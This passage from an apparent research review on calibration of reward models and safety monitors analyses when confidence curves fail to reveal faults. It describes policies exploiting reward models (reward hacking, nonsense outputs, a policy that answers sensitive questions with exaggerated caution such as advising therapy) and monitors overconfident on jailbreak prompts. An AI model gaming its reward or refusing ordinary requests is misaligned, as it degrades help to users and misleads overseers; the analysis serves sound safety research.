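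Cattelan and Silva then calculated a different confidence from the same logits, without changing the network. They subtracted the average logit from each logit, divided by the logits' p-norm (a measure of their overall size), and took the largest result. They chose p, the only adjustable number, using 5,000 images and tested on the other 45,000. Accuracy no longer fell as confidence rose, and the classifier could now decide 55% of cases with a 2% error rate. Its score for ordering cases by confidence improved from 0.44 to 0.17, where 0 is ideal and 1 is random.

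The verdicts and labels were the same before and after, so neither wrong labels nor bad features alone can explain the fall. The logits contained the information needed to rank the verdicts, but the confidence formula lost much of it. The network may still have spurious features, but this fall was not evidence of them.

An invented example shows how the usual formula can lose information. Suppose one image's top logit is 8, the next is 3 and the other 998 are each 1. A second image's top two logits are 8 and 7.5, and the rest are each −1. The second image is nearly tied between two classes, yet its top class gets a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the first, because the first image's many small logits together take up much of the probability. The gap between the top two logits is 5 for the first image and 0.5 for the second, which is a more sensible order. For EfficientNet-V2-XL,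 using this gap as the confidence improved the score to 0.19, almost as good as the tuned method.

A new confidence measure based on logit normalisation clearly improved the order in 58 of the 84 classifiers, and made little or no difference in the other 26. Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause of poor order, but their results disproved this, since classifiers with very high confidences tended to have a better order and those with a poor order were often underconfident. They suspected that label smoothing, among other techniques, was the cause. Xia and colleagues later found that many of the classifiers with a poor order had been trained with label smoothing, and that the same kind of logit normalisation largely corrected the order.

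This repair doesn't work for reward models or for monitors with two verdicts. Their confidence already depends only on the gap between two scores, so they have no small logits to distort it. Dividing two centred logits by their size also gives the same number for every input, so the result can't rank inputs by confidence. If such a model's accuracy falls with confidence, a better measure of confidence would need other information, such as the absolute level of the scores or the disagreement between several models.

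### Confidence in answers that are reliably wrong

A model can also be confident in errors that rescaling would not reveal. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. Before this training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training.

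One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, still gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer. Its confidence correlated more strongly with how concentrated its answers were (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Concentration doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If a model puts 97% on any one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its concentration is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

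Even so, these errors don't show a falling accuracy curve. Yax and colleagues plotted confidence for each level of accuracy, not accuracy for each level of confidence, and the correlation of 0.81 suggests that accuracy generally rose with confidence. The errors also don't look like a result of training for too long. The models learned to follow concentration early on, and later learned to predict their actual accuracy, but only for questions similar to those in training.

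### How to test a reward model for this fault

None of these experiments tracked a reward model's accuracy curve during training. A developer could do this by saving the model at regular intervals, training well past the point where held-out loss is lowest, and drawing the curve for both training pairs and held-out pairs at each save. Each bin should hold a fixed share of the judgements, such as the most confident tenth, because inflated confidence moves judgements into higher ranges. Berta and colleagues note that repeated passes through the data bring a risk of overfitting that a single pass largely avoids, so the number of passes is a natural variable to test.

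Training pairs and held-out pairs may differ in difficulty. Verhoeven and colleagues' design avoids this problem because every comparison is in the training set for some models and held out for others, so both curves can cover the same comparisons.

If overfitting causes the fall, held-out accuracy should rise with confidence early in training and fall with confidence later, while accuracy on the training data keeps rising with confidence. If both fall with confidence from the beginning, that would point to wrong labels or a misleading cue. If the held-out accuracies stay the same while the confidences go up, training has only inflated the confidence, and recalibration can correct it.

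## What do reward models show on held-out comparisons?

Several teams have measured how a reward model's accuracy varies on held-out comparisons. Accuracy generally rises with the gap between the two responses' scores, but it drops when both scores are high. It is easy to mistake this drop for accuracy that falls with confidence.

The two results have different horizontal axes. Suppose a reward model scores one pair of responses 6 and 5, and another pair −2 and −3. The margin is 1 for both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73% confidence for both, even though the level of the scores differs. The margin measures the model's confidence about which response is better, while the level is its estimate of how good both are.

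### Accuracy rises with the margin

Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the margin on held-out comparisons and compared the results with the Bradley–Terry prediction. The accuracy of a model trained and tested only on helpfulness matched the prediction very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. They trained each model on each comparison only once, which limits overfitting.

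These results hold for comparisons like those in training. Models trained on helpfulness alone scored far below chance when tested on harmlessness, because the more helpful response to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. A reward model can therefore have a nearly perfect curve of accuracy against confidence on one kind of comparison and systematically score the wrong response higher on another.

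*WildReward* used a different kind of reward model, which learns from users' reactions to single responses. It gives each response an expected satisfaction score from 1 to 4, so the margin between two responses is at most 3 and can't be read directly as a probability. On the normal pairs of RM-Bench, in which the right and wrong responses share a style, accuracy improved steadily as the minimum margin rose. About half of the comparisons had a margin of at least 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of them.

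The 4-billion-parameter version of the model was right on 77.0% of all normal pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version was right on 78.4%. They must therefore have been right on about 67% to 70% of the half they were less confident about.

### Mediocre models also have rising curves

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a reason to expect accuracy to rise with the margin. A moderate error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order of two responses whose scores are far apart. The paper tested this with artificial preferences. In one version, the true scores were spaced evenly without changing their order, so that no two responses were very close. Models learned this version more accurately, especially from small samples, and the advantage was greatest on the closest pairs.

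A similar argument works for reward models, although their margins are estimates and the margins in that experiment were true differences. Suppose that true differences in quality and the model's errors in estimating them both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The model is then right on 75% of comparisons, which is typical of real reward models. At estimated margins of 1, 2 and 3, it is right 76%, 92% and 98% of the time.

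Accuracy can fall as the margin grows if a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 95% of comparisons and 5 on the other 5%. Accuracy is then 96% at a margin of 1 and 98% at 2, but 88% at 3 and 63% at 4. This model is still right on 84% of comparisons overall, more than the model whose curve keeps rising. A rising curve on held-out data suggests that the model has few very large errors, but it doesn't show that the model is good.

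### What the calibration figures leave out

Many papers on reward models report ECE instead of a curve. *WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.76% for its model, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. The team fitted Platt scaling on half of the comparisons to turn margins into probabilities and measured ECE on the other half, so the 2.76% is the error that remains after recalibration.

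*RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models that give an uncertainty range with every score. The team trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. ECE was mostly below 0.10. The smaller models gave most comparisons a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the few verdicts where their probabilities were further from 50%. However, the team considered only training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, which partly explains the low figures.

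*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECE for confidence about a single response's grade, not about which of two responses is better. Its models give each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, and the team merged these scores into three grades: bad, normal and good. On RewardBench, ECE was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% for a version also trained on quality labels.

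The quality labels helped with one task but not the other. The accuracy published beside the ECEs, which apparently refers to the three grades, rose from 81% to 91%, while accuracy on RewardBench's comparisons fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes a problem with computing ECE for comparisons. If researchers always list the preferred response first, "the first response is better" is always true, so only a model that always gives it a probability of 1 has an ECE of zero. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by including each comparison in both orders. This makes its diagrams symmetric about the centre, so any fall in accuracy at high confidence would appear twice, once near a probability of 1 and once near 0, but the second appearance would not be additional evidence.

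*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that adding wrong labels to the training data lowered ECE on RewardBench. Wrong labels probably do this by making people's choices look less unanimous, so the model learns narrower margins. If people prefer a response 95% of the time, the best margin is 2.94. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers the apparent share to 77% and the best margin to 1.21. Narrower margins can correct an overconfident model's probabilities even though the model has learned from worse data.

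If the most confident tenth of judgements are right 50 percentage points less often than their confidence implies and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is still only 5%.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared reward models on RewardBench2, where each model must pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but not always. The paper suggests that confidence may predict correctness less well in mathematics and in following precise instructions, because one small mistake can make an entire answer wrong. If so, a curve that pools these tasks with others could hide the difference.

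### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests how unfamiliar text affects a reward model. The team used a small open model from the OpenAssistant project and human comparisons in which the prompt contained a text to summarise and the two responses were summaries of it. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

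| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translated responses made the model less accurate and worse calibrated. Translated prompts made it slightly less accurate but better calibrated.

The team also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a modest share of the words in the responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence dropped too, and calibration was better than on the original text. This better calibration is weak reassurance, because a model that only guesses can be perfectly calibrated, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still apply to such scrambled summaries.

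Accuracy fell less than the team expected, even with completely random prompts. A reward model that can often pick the preferred summary without a readable source text probably relies on features of the summaries alone, such as fluency or length. It could give a high score to a fluent summary that misreports the source. Measuring accuracy or ECE on ordinary prompts would not reveal this.

LeVine and colleagues report averages, so their results don't show whether accuracy fell with confidence on the unfamiliar text.

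### Accuracy drops when both scores are high

Bai and colleagues also looked at the level of the scores. They kept only the comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy dropped as they raised it. They name three causes that could combine to produce this:

- Telling two sophisticated responses apart may take more ability.
- The training data contain fewer very good responses to learn from.
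- Two responses that both have high scores have similar scores, so they are harder to tell apart.

The last cause lowers accuracy even in a model without any fault. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For two randomly chosen responses, the average margin is 1.13 and accuracy is 73%. If both responses score more than one standard deviation above the mean, the average margin falls to 0.47 and accuracy to 61%.

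As the threshold on the level rises, the margins shrink, so the model's confidence and accuracy fall together, as they should in a sound model. The drop is therefore not a case of accuracy falling as confidence rises.

To find out whether a model is less accurate on good responses, researchers would have to compare its accuracy on pairs with the same margin but different score levels. Suppose that, at a margin of 1, a model is right on 78% of low-scoring pairs and 68% of high-scoring ones. With equal numbers of both, pooled accuracy is 73%, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The usual curve would then look perfect, although the model is overconfident about good responses and underconfident about poor ones.

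Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse a property of the Bradley–Terry model that could produce such errors. In their example, people prefer response A to a weak response C 99% of the time, and response B to C 98% of the time. The formula then implies that people prefer A to B 67% of the time. Suppose that two trained models both learn the right probability for B against C, but give A a 99.99% and a 98.01% chance against C. Each is only about one percentage point from the truth. But the first model now gives A a 99.5% chance against B, and the second gives it 50%. (The paper states 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

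A small error in comparing strong responses with much weaker ones can thus make a reward model confidently wrong about which of two strong responses is better. Direct comparisons between strong responses would correct this, but the training data lack them.

Bai and colleagues later collected more comparisons between strong responses and trained a new preference model on all their data. It was right on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from their early models, 70% of those between responses that an earlier preference model had helped to select, and 67% of those between responses from models trained with reinforcement learning. The responses improved from each set to the next, so the falling accuracy is consistent with the drop at high levels. But these figures do not separate the three causes, because better responses may also be more alike.

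*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found a larger difference with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The original rubrics agreed with a reference judge on 66.2% of pairs with low rewards but 40.3% of pairs with high rewards. After the team refined the rubrics using four pairs of excellent responses, agreement on the high-reward pairs rose to 49.2%. The two groups of pairs came from different language models, so the reward level may not explain the whole difference.

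### Are the models well calibrated or not?

Bai and colleagues describe their preference models as well calibrated, but later state that the models become "less calibrated at higher scores" and cite their calibration plot as evidence. That plot's horizontal axis is the margin between the two responses' scores, so it mixes high-scoring and low-scoring pairs and cannot show how calibration changes at high scores. Another plot separates pairs by score level, but it shows only their accuracy, not the confidence needed to judge calibration.

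The plots show that accuracy follows the margin closely on familiar comparisons and is lower when both responses score highly. Calibration may well get worse at high scores too, as the team's reinforcement learning results suggest, but neither plot tests this.

### Three confident errors that the curve missed

The same preference models were right on 86% of comparisons in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with the human average of 75% that another team had reported. The largest model still made three very confident errors of the kind seen in the question about American presidential elections. The misleading answer to that question gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, rather than 538.

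The main calibration curve, which covered only machine-written responses like those in training, did not show this fault. Its labels also came from crowdworkers, so if a polished mistake misleads both the crowdworker and the preference model, the model's error counts as a correct judgement.

The researchers checked the crowdworkers' choices against their own on about 320 comparisons. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, but it agreed even more often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned to predict.

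### How many published curves fall?

None of these studies reports that a reward model's accuracy falls as the margin grows, but few of them published results that could show such a fall. Bai and colleagues, *RewardUQ* and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* plotted accuracy for separate ranges of confidence, and *WildReward* plotted selective accuracy. The others published only ECEs or overall accuracies. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* noted in 2024 that very few papers had studied the calibration of reward models.

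The published curves probably also overrepresent well-calibrated models. *RewardUQ* filtered its models by expected calibration error, and *WildReward* presents good calibration as an advantage of its method. No study trained a faulty reward model to test whether its accuracy would fall as its confidence rose.

*WildReward* tested eight existing reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and three were right less than half the time. One of them, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the hard pairs. If its signed confidence is roughly symmetric on those pairs, Jones and colleagues' result implies that its selective accuracy there falls as the confidence threshold rises. *WildReward* plotted accuracy against confidence only for its own model, and only on the normal pairs.

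## Does the curve reveal what an optimiser can exploit?

An optimiser searches for the responses with the highest scores, and it may find ones too rare to appear in a held-out test set of typical responses.

Developers optimise against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses more often. Both methods change the responses the developer ends up with. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the policy may then favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that good predictions on those data don't guarantee good behaviour on the new outputs.

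### One bad response in 10,000

Suppose one response in 10,000 is poor but outscores all the others. A test set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so the chance that it includes at least one such response is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or 18%. If the developer samples 10,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it is poor is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. Even if the test set includes one of these poor responses, a single confident error barely changes the accuracy curve.

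Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer responses. Developers often limit it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the original model gives a response with probability p, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of log(1/p). For a probability of one in 10,000, this is 9.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Bai and colleagues report divergences typically below 100 nats. Even 25 nats would allow a policy to always give a response that the original model gives once in 72 billion attempts, which is too rare for any test set to cover. Training may never reach such a response because it moves in small steps, but the KL limit wouldn't prevent it.

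### Accuracy can rise with every margin and the fault still be there

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies problems whose answers can be checked. In one of its examples, the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and the scores of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling first improves accuracy and then harms it, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

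n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The formula gives an n* of about 3,000. It is only a rough guide to scale, and accuracy in fact starts to drop well before that:

| Answers sampled | Chance that the highest-scoring one is right |
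|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 58% |

The usual accuracy curve does not reveal this. If we pair right answers with wrong ones at random, the right answer's lead in score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + 1.25², or 2.56. At a margin of m, the odds that the higher-scoring answer is right are exp(2m/2.56). Accuracy is therefore 69%, 83%, 91% and 96% at margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it never falls as the margin grows. An optimiser could still exploit this reward model even if temperature scaling made it perfectly calibrated on such pairs.

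The event probability curve, which shows the share of right answers at each score, peaks at 75% for a score of 2.8 and falls to 56% at a score of 5. It must fall when two bell curves have different widths. But only 2.5% of answers score above 2.8, and only one in 32,000 scores above 5. If a researcher sorted 2,000 answers by score into twenty equal bins, the expected share of right answers would still be slightly higher in the top bin than in the one below, because the test set has almost no data where the curve falls.

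*Chasing the Tail* derives a similar theoretical result for reinforcement learning with a KL limit. Errors among high-reward responses do exponentially more damage than errors among low-reward ones. A reward model that is inaccurate only on high-reward responses can therefore look acceptable while the policy stays close to the original model, but the policy's win rate collapses as the KL divergence from that model grows.

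### Two preference models that stop agreeing

To test their preference models, Bai and colleagues split the human comparisons in half and trained a separate model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy's responses higher than the independent one did.

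The team repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually diverged at every size. Larger preference models were more robust. On held-out comparisons, the accuracy of this kind of preference model had risen with the margin almost exactly as predicted, so a nearly ideal accuracy curve didn't rule out over-optimisation.

The gap between the two scores probably understates the problem. Bai and colleagues caution that the two preference models may fail in the same way, and both were trained on similar conversations rated by the same pool of crowdworkers. If both overrate polished mistakes, they will both give high scores to a policy that produces them. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of later policies directly, the policies had improved, but not by the amounts the preference models predicted.

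In one example of exploitation, an earlier policy answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. When crowdworkers built the harmlessness data, they chose the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained few examples of an excellent answer to a harmful request. A developer can check for this without new labels by comparing the policy's scores with the range the calibration test covered.

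### Over-optimisation against a known standard

Human labels are too expensive for measuring over-optimisation in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team held out 10% of these and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

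The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence because d is its square root. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

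The team also rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preferences on validation data, which is a form of temperature scaling. Rescaling doesn't change which response scores highest, so it can't affect best-of-n sampling. Reward models that were well calibrated on average were therefore still over-optimised.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a high proxy score may overstate quality. The simpler one is random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each extra point of proxy score, so noise makes the curve shallower but never makes it fall. If the variances are equal, for example, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by half a point.

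The other reason is that a pattern in the training data may not hold elsewhere. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the fall in their experiments. Held-out data rarely reveal this kind of error because the pattern holds there too.

The experiments did, however, give weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Validation loss might therefore indicate how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, even if the shape of its accuracy curve doesn't.

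*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how this limit depends on the amount of training data. In its theoretical model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K from the original can improve on it by at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data don't show how good the rest are. This limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

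With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit takes over at about 6.4 nats. Beyond that, optimisation can't add to the guaranteed gain, and it raises the risk of exploiting errors. To test the theory, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. An accuracy curve doesn't show how much data the reward model learned from, so it can't show where the second limit takes over either.

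### High accuracy, useless robots

Held-out accuracy can predict the results of optimisation very poorly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The comparisons followed a known true reward, so the team could also train a policy on that reward and compare the results.

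| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failed policies higher than the successful ones, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain these failures. On the itch task, the failed policies scored 16.6 on average and the successful ones 10.3. Under a Bradley–Terry model, this difference corresponds to 99.8% confidence in the wrong policy. The differences on the other two tasks were much larger.

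In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a small distance. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, where lowering the signed difference also reduces the distance. But the optimiser could keep lowering the signed difference by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Few if any recorded attempts did this, so held-out comparisons couldn't reveal the error at any level of confidence.

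Tien and colleagues then varied the features available to the reward model. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to policy performance throughout. Some changes raised it but made the resulting policy worse, and some reward models with more than 99% test accuracy produced bad policies.

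These robots are much simpler than language models, and a computer generated the attempts by adding noise to an expert's actions. Real preference data may be more varied. But the experiment shows that a reward model can fail without overfitting, since this one was about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on training comparisons.

### Preference scores above 0.8

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's confidence with judged quality on the optimised policy's own outputs. They took the policy's response to a prompt and a reference response from the model before reinforcement learning, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in reward between the two into a preference score.

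A preference score of 0.8 should mean that the policy's response wins 80% of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which response was better. Preference scores at first tracked the judged win rates, but Fu and colleagues write that the relationship "weakens" above about 0.8. This means that high scores were less well calibrated, but the win rate could have either levelled off or dropped, so it isn't evidence that accuracy fell with confidence.

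When the team trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, directly on the raw reward, the training curves did show the win rate falling over time while the reward kept rising. After one pass through the data, the trained model won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model it had started from. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". The reward model used here had an ordinary test accuracy of about 70%.

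A language model's verdict is only a proxy for human judgement. Fu and colleagues checked a judge by having two of the authors rate 200 comparisons. The two raters agreed with each other on 78% of them and with the judge on about 75%. But that judge was GPT-5-nano, not DeepSeek-V3, and the responses came from training with the team's remedy, which largely avoided the failure. The check therefore provides little evidence about the range above 0.8.

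### What bounding the reward achieved

The team's remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the preference score as the reward. Since that score can't exceed 1, a policy gains little by pushing an already high score higher. Raising the margin over the reference response from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

With PAR, the Gemma2-2B policy won 70.8% of the length-adjusted comparisons instead of 0.1%, and its win rate stayed high during a second pass through the data. In one set of runs, capping the raw reward also reduced the damage. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean, however, gave a win rate of 0%. The running mean can rise with the rewards, so this limit probably moved upwards during training.

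PAR doesn't repair the reward model, and its results varied with the policy and training method. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of responses, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With PAR it also fell, but only to about 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward led to a lasting decline, and the raw reward finished slightly ahead under GRPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before the policy gets worse.

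### When a very high score says nothing about quality

Even random errors can stop high scores from indicating high quality if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true quality and X is the reward model's error. They consider only responses whose reward is at least t, and increase t.

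Their result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The average quality of the selected responses returns to the average over all responses if

- quality and error are independent, and average quality is finite;
- the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error;
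- extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, so that for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

Under these conditions, a high enough score is no evidence of quality, because it almost certainly comes from a huge error that is unrelated to quality. If instead the error has light enough tails and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit.

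The two hypothetical reward models below show the difference. In both, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have a variance of 3. The first model's errors are also normally distributed, while the second's follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

| Minimum reward | Average quality, light-tailed error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
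|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 7.53 | 0.10 |

At a minimum reward of 2, the heavy-tailed reward model selects better responses than the other model, so a test at that level would favour the model that fails at higher minimums. In a test set of 2,000 responses, the heavy-tailed model would give only about 19 a reward above 5, and about two a reward above 10.

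A limit on KL divergence doesn't help when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose rewards above x have a probability of about 1/x³. A policy that gets a reward of 1,000 in one response out of 100 raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Getting a reward of one million in one response out of 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The average reward can therefore be as high as we like while the policy barely changes and its true quality doesn't improve.

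Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the rewards had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its rewards for random sequences of tokens were harder to interpret. The team also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but the ones they found were very improbable. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find better sequences.

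Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because the reassuring theorem also requires the reward's errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard bell curve and the reward is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from these responses, and average quality stops growing. (The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but the stated distributions lead to 1.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall although open reward models appear light-tailed.

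Bounding the reward removes heavy tails, but this is a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if developers clipped its reward.

### Measuring the curve again after optimisation

A curve from held-out data covers the responses that a reward model scores before optimisation. Developers need to label the optimised policy's outputs and redraw the curve to learn whether an optimiser has found an exploitable region. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes calibration among the highest scores as a signal of reward hacking in best-of-n sampling. It likewise presents its method as an audit that requires independent ground truth.

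This question is easiest to study when answers can be checked automatically. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge that gives the probability that an answer is right. The team compared those probabilities with the answer key for all 25,600 answers from each training run. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had exploited the judge. These figures don't show whether accuracy rose at every level of confidence, but the same labels would be enough to draw the curve.

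Whether the curve reveals a fault depends on which responses are compared. Suppose a reward model adds five points to any flattering response, and the optimised policy now flatters in every response. When the reward model compares two of these responses, the five points cancel out, so accuracy could still rise with the margin, as it should. When it compares one of them with an equally good response from the original model, it is 99.3% confident that the flattering response is better. Developers should therefore include comparisons between optimised and original responses, as Fu and colleagues did.

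Averages can hide the problem even when they are taken over the right outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that comparing mean rewards misses differences among the highest rewards, which have more influence on training. It therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards after every 300 training steps.

A new curve also goes out of date as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting comparisons from their latest policies and retraining both the preference models and the policies about once a week. In a test with data sets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose training data included these newer responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead updates the reward model without new labels, which made the model more accurate on the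 current policy's outputs and raised the final reward.

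## What do harmful-content monitors show?

Published tests of harmful-content monitors mostly find overconfidence. In the most detailed test, the more confident half of the verdicts was still clearly more accurate than the other half. In a few results, accuracy appears to fall as confidence rises, but most of these have an explanation other than a fault in the monitor.

### An audit of nine monitors

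Liu and colleagues audited nine monitors on twelve public benchmarks of prompts and responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Several monitors, including Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts on one large set of prompts with more than 90% confidence. Six of the nine tended to be overconfident, but MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis Guard did not. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct.

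Calibration also depended on which language model wrote the text. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala. Each set had only about 60 responses, so some of the difference may be noise. All nine monitors had an ECE of 0% on GPT-4's responses, which were mostly clear refusals.

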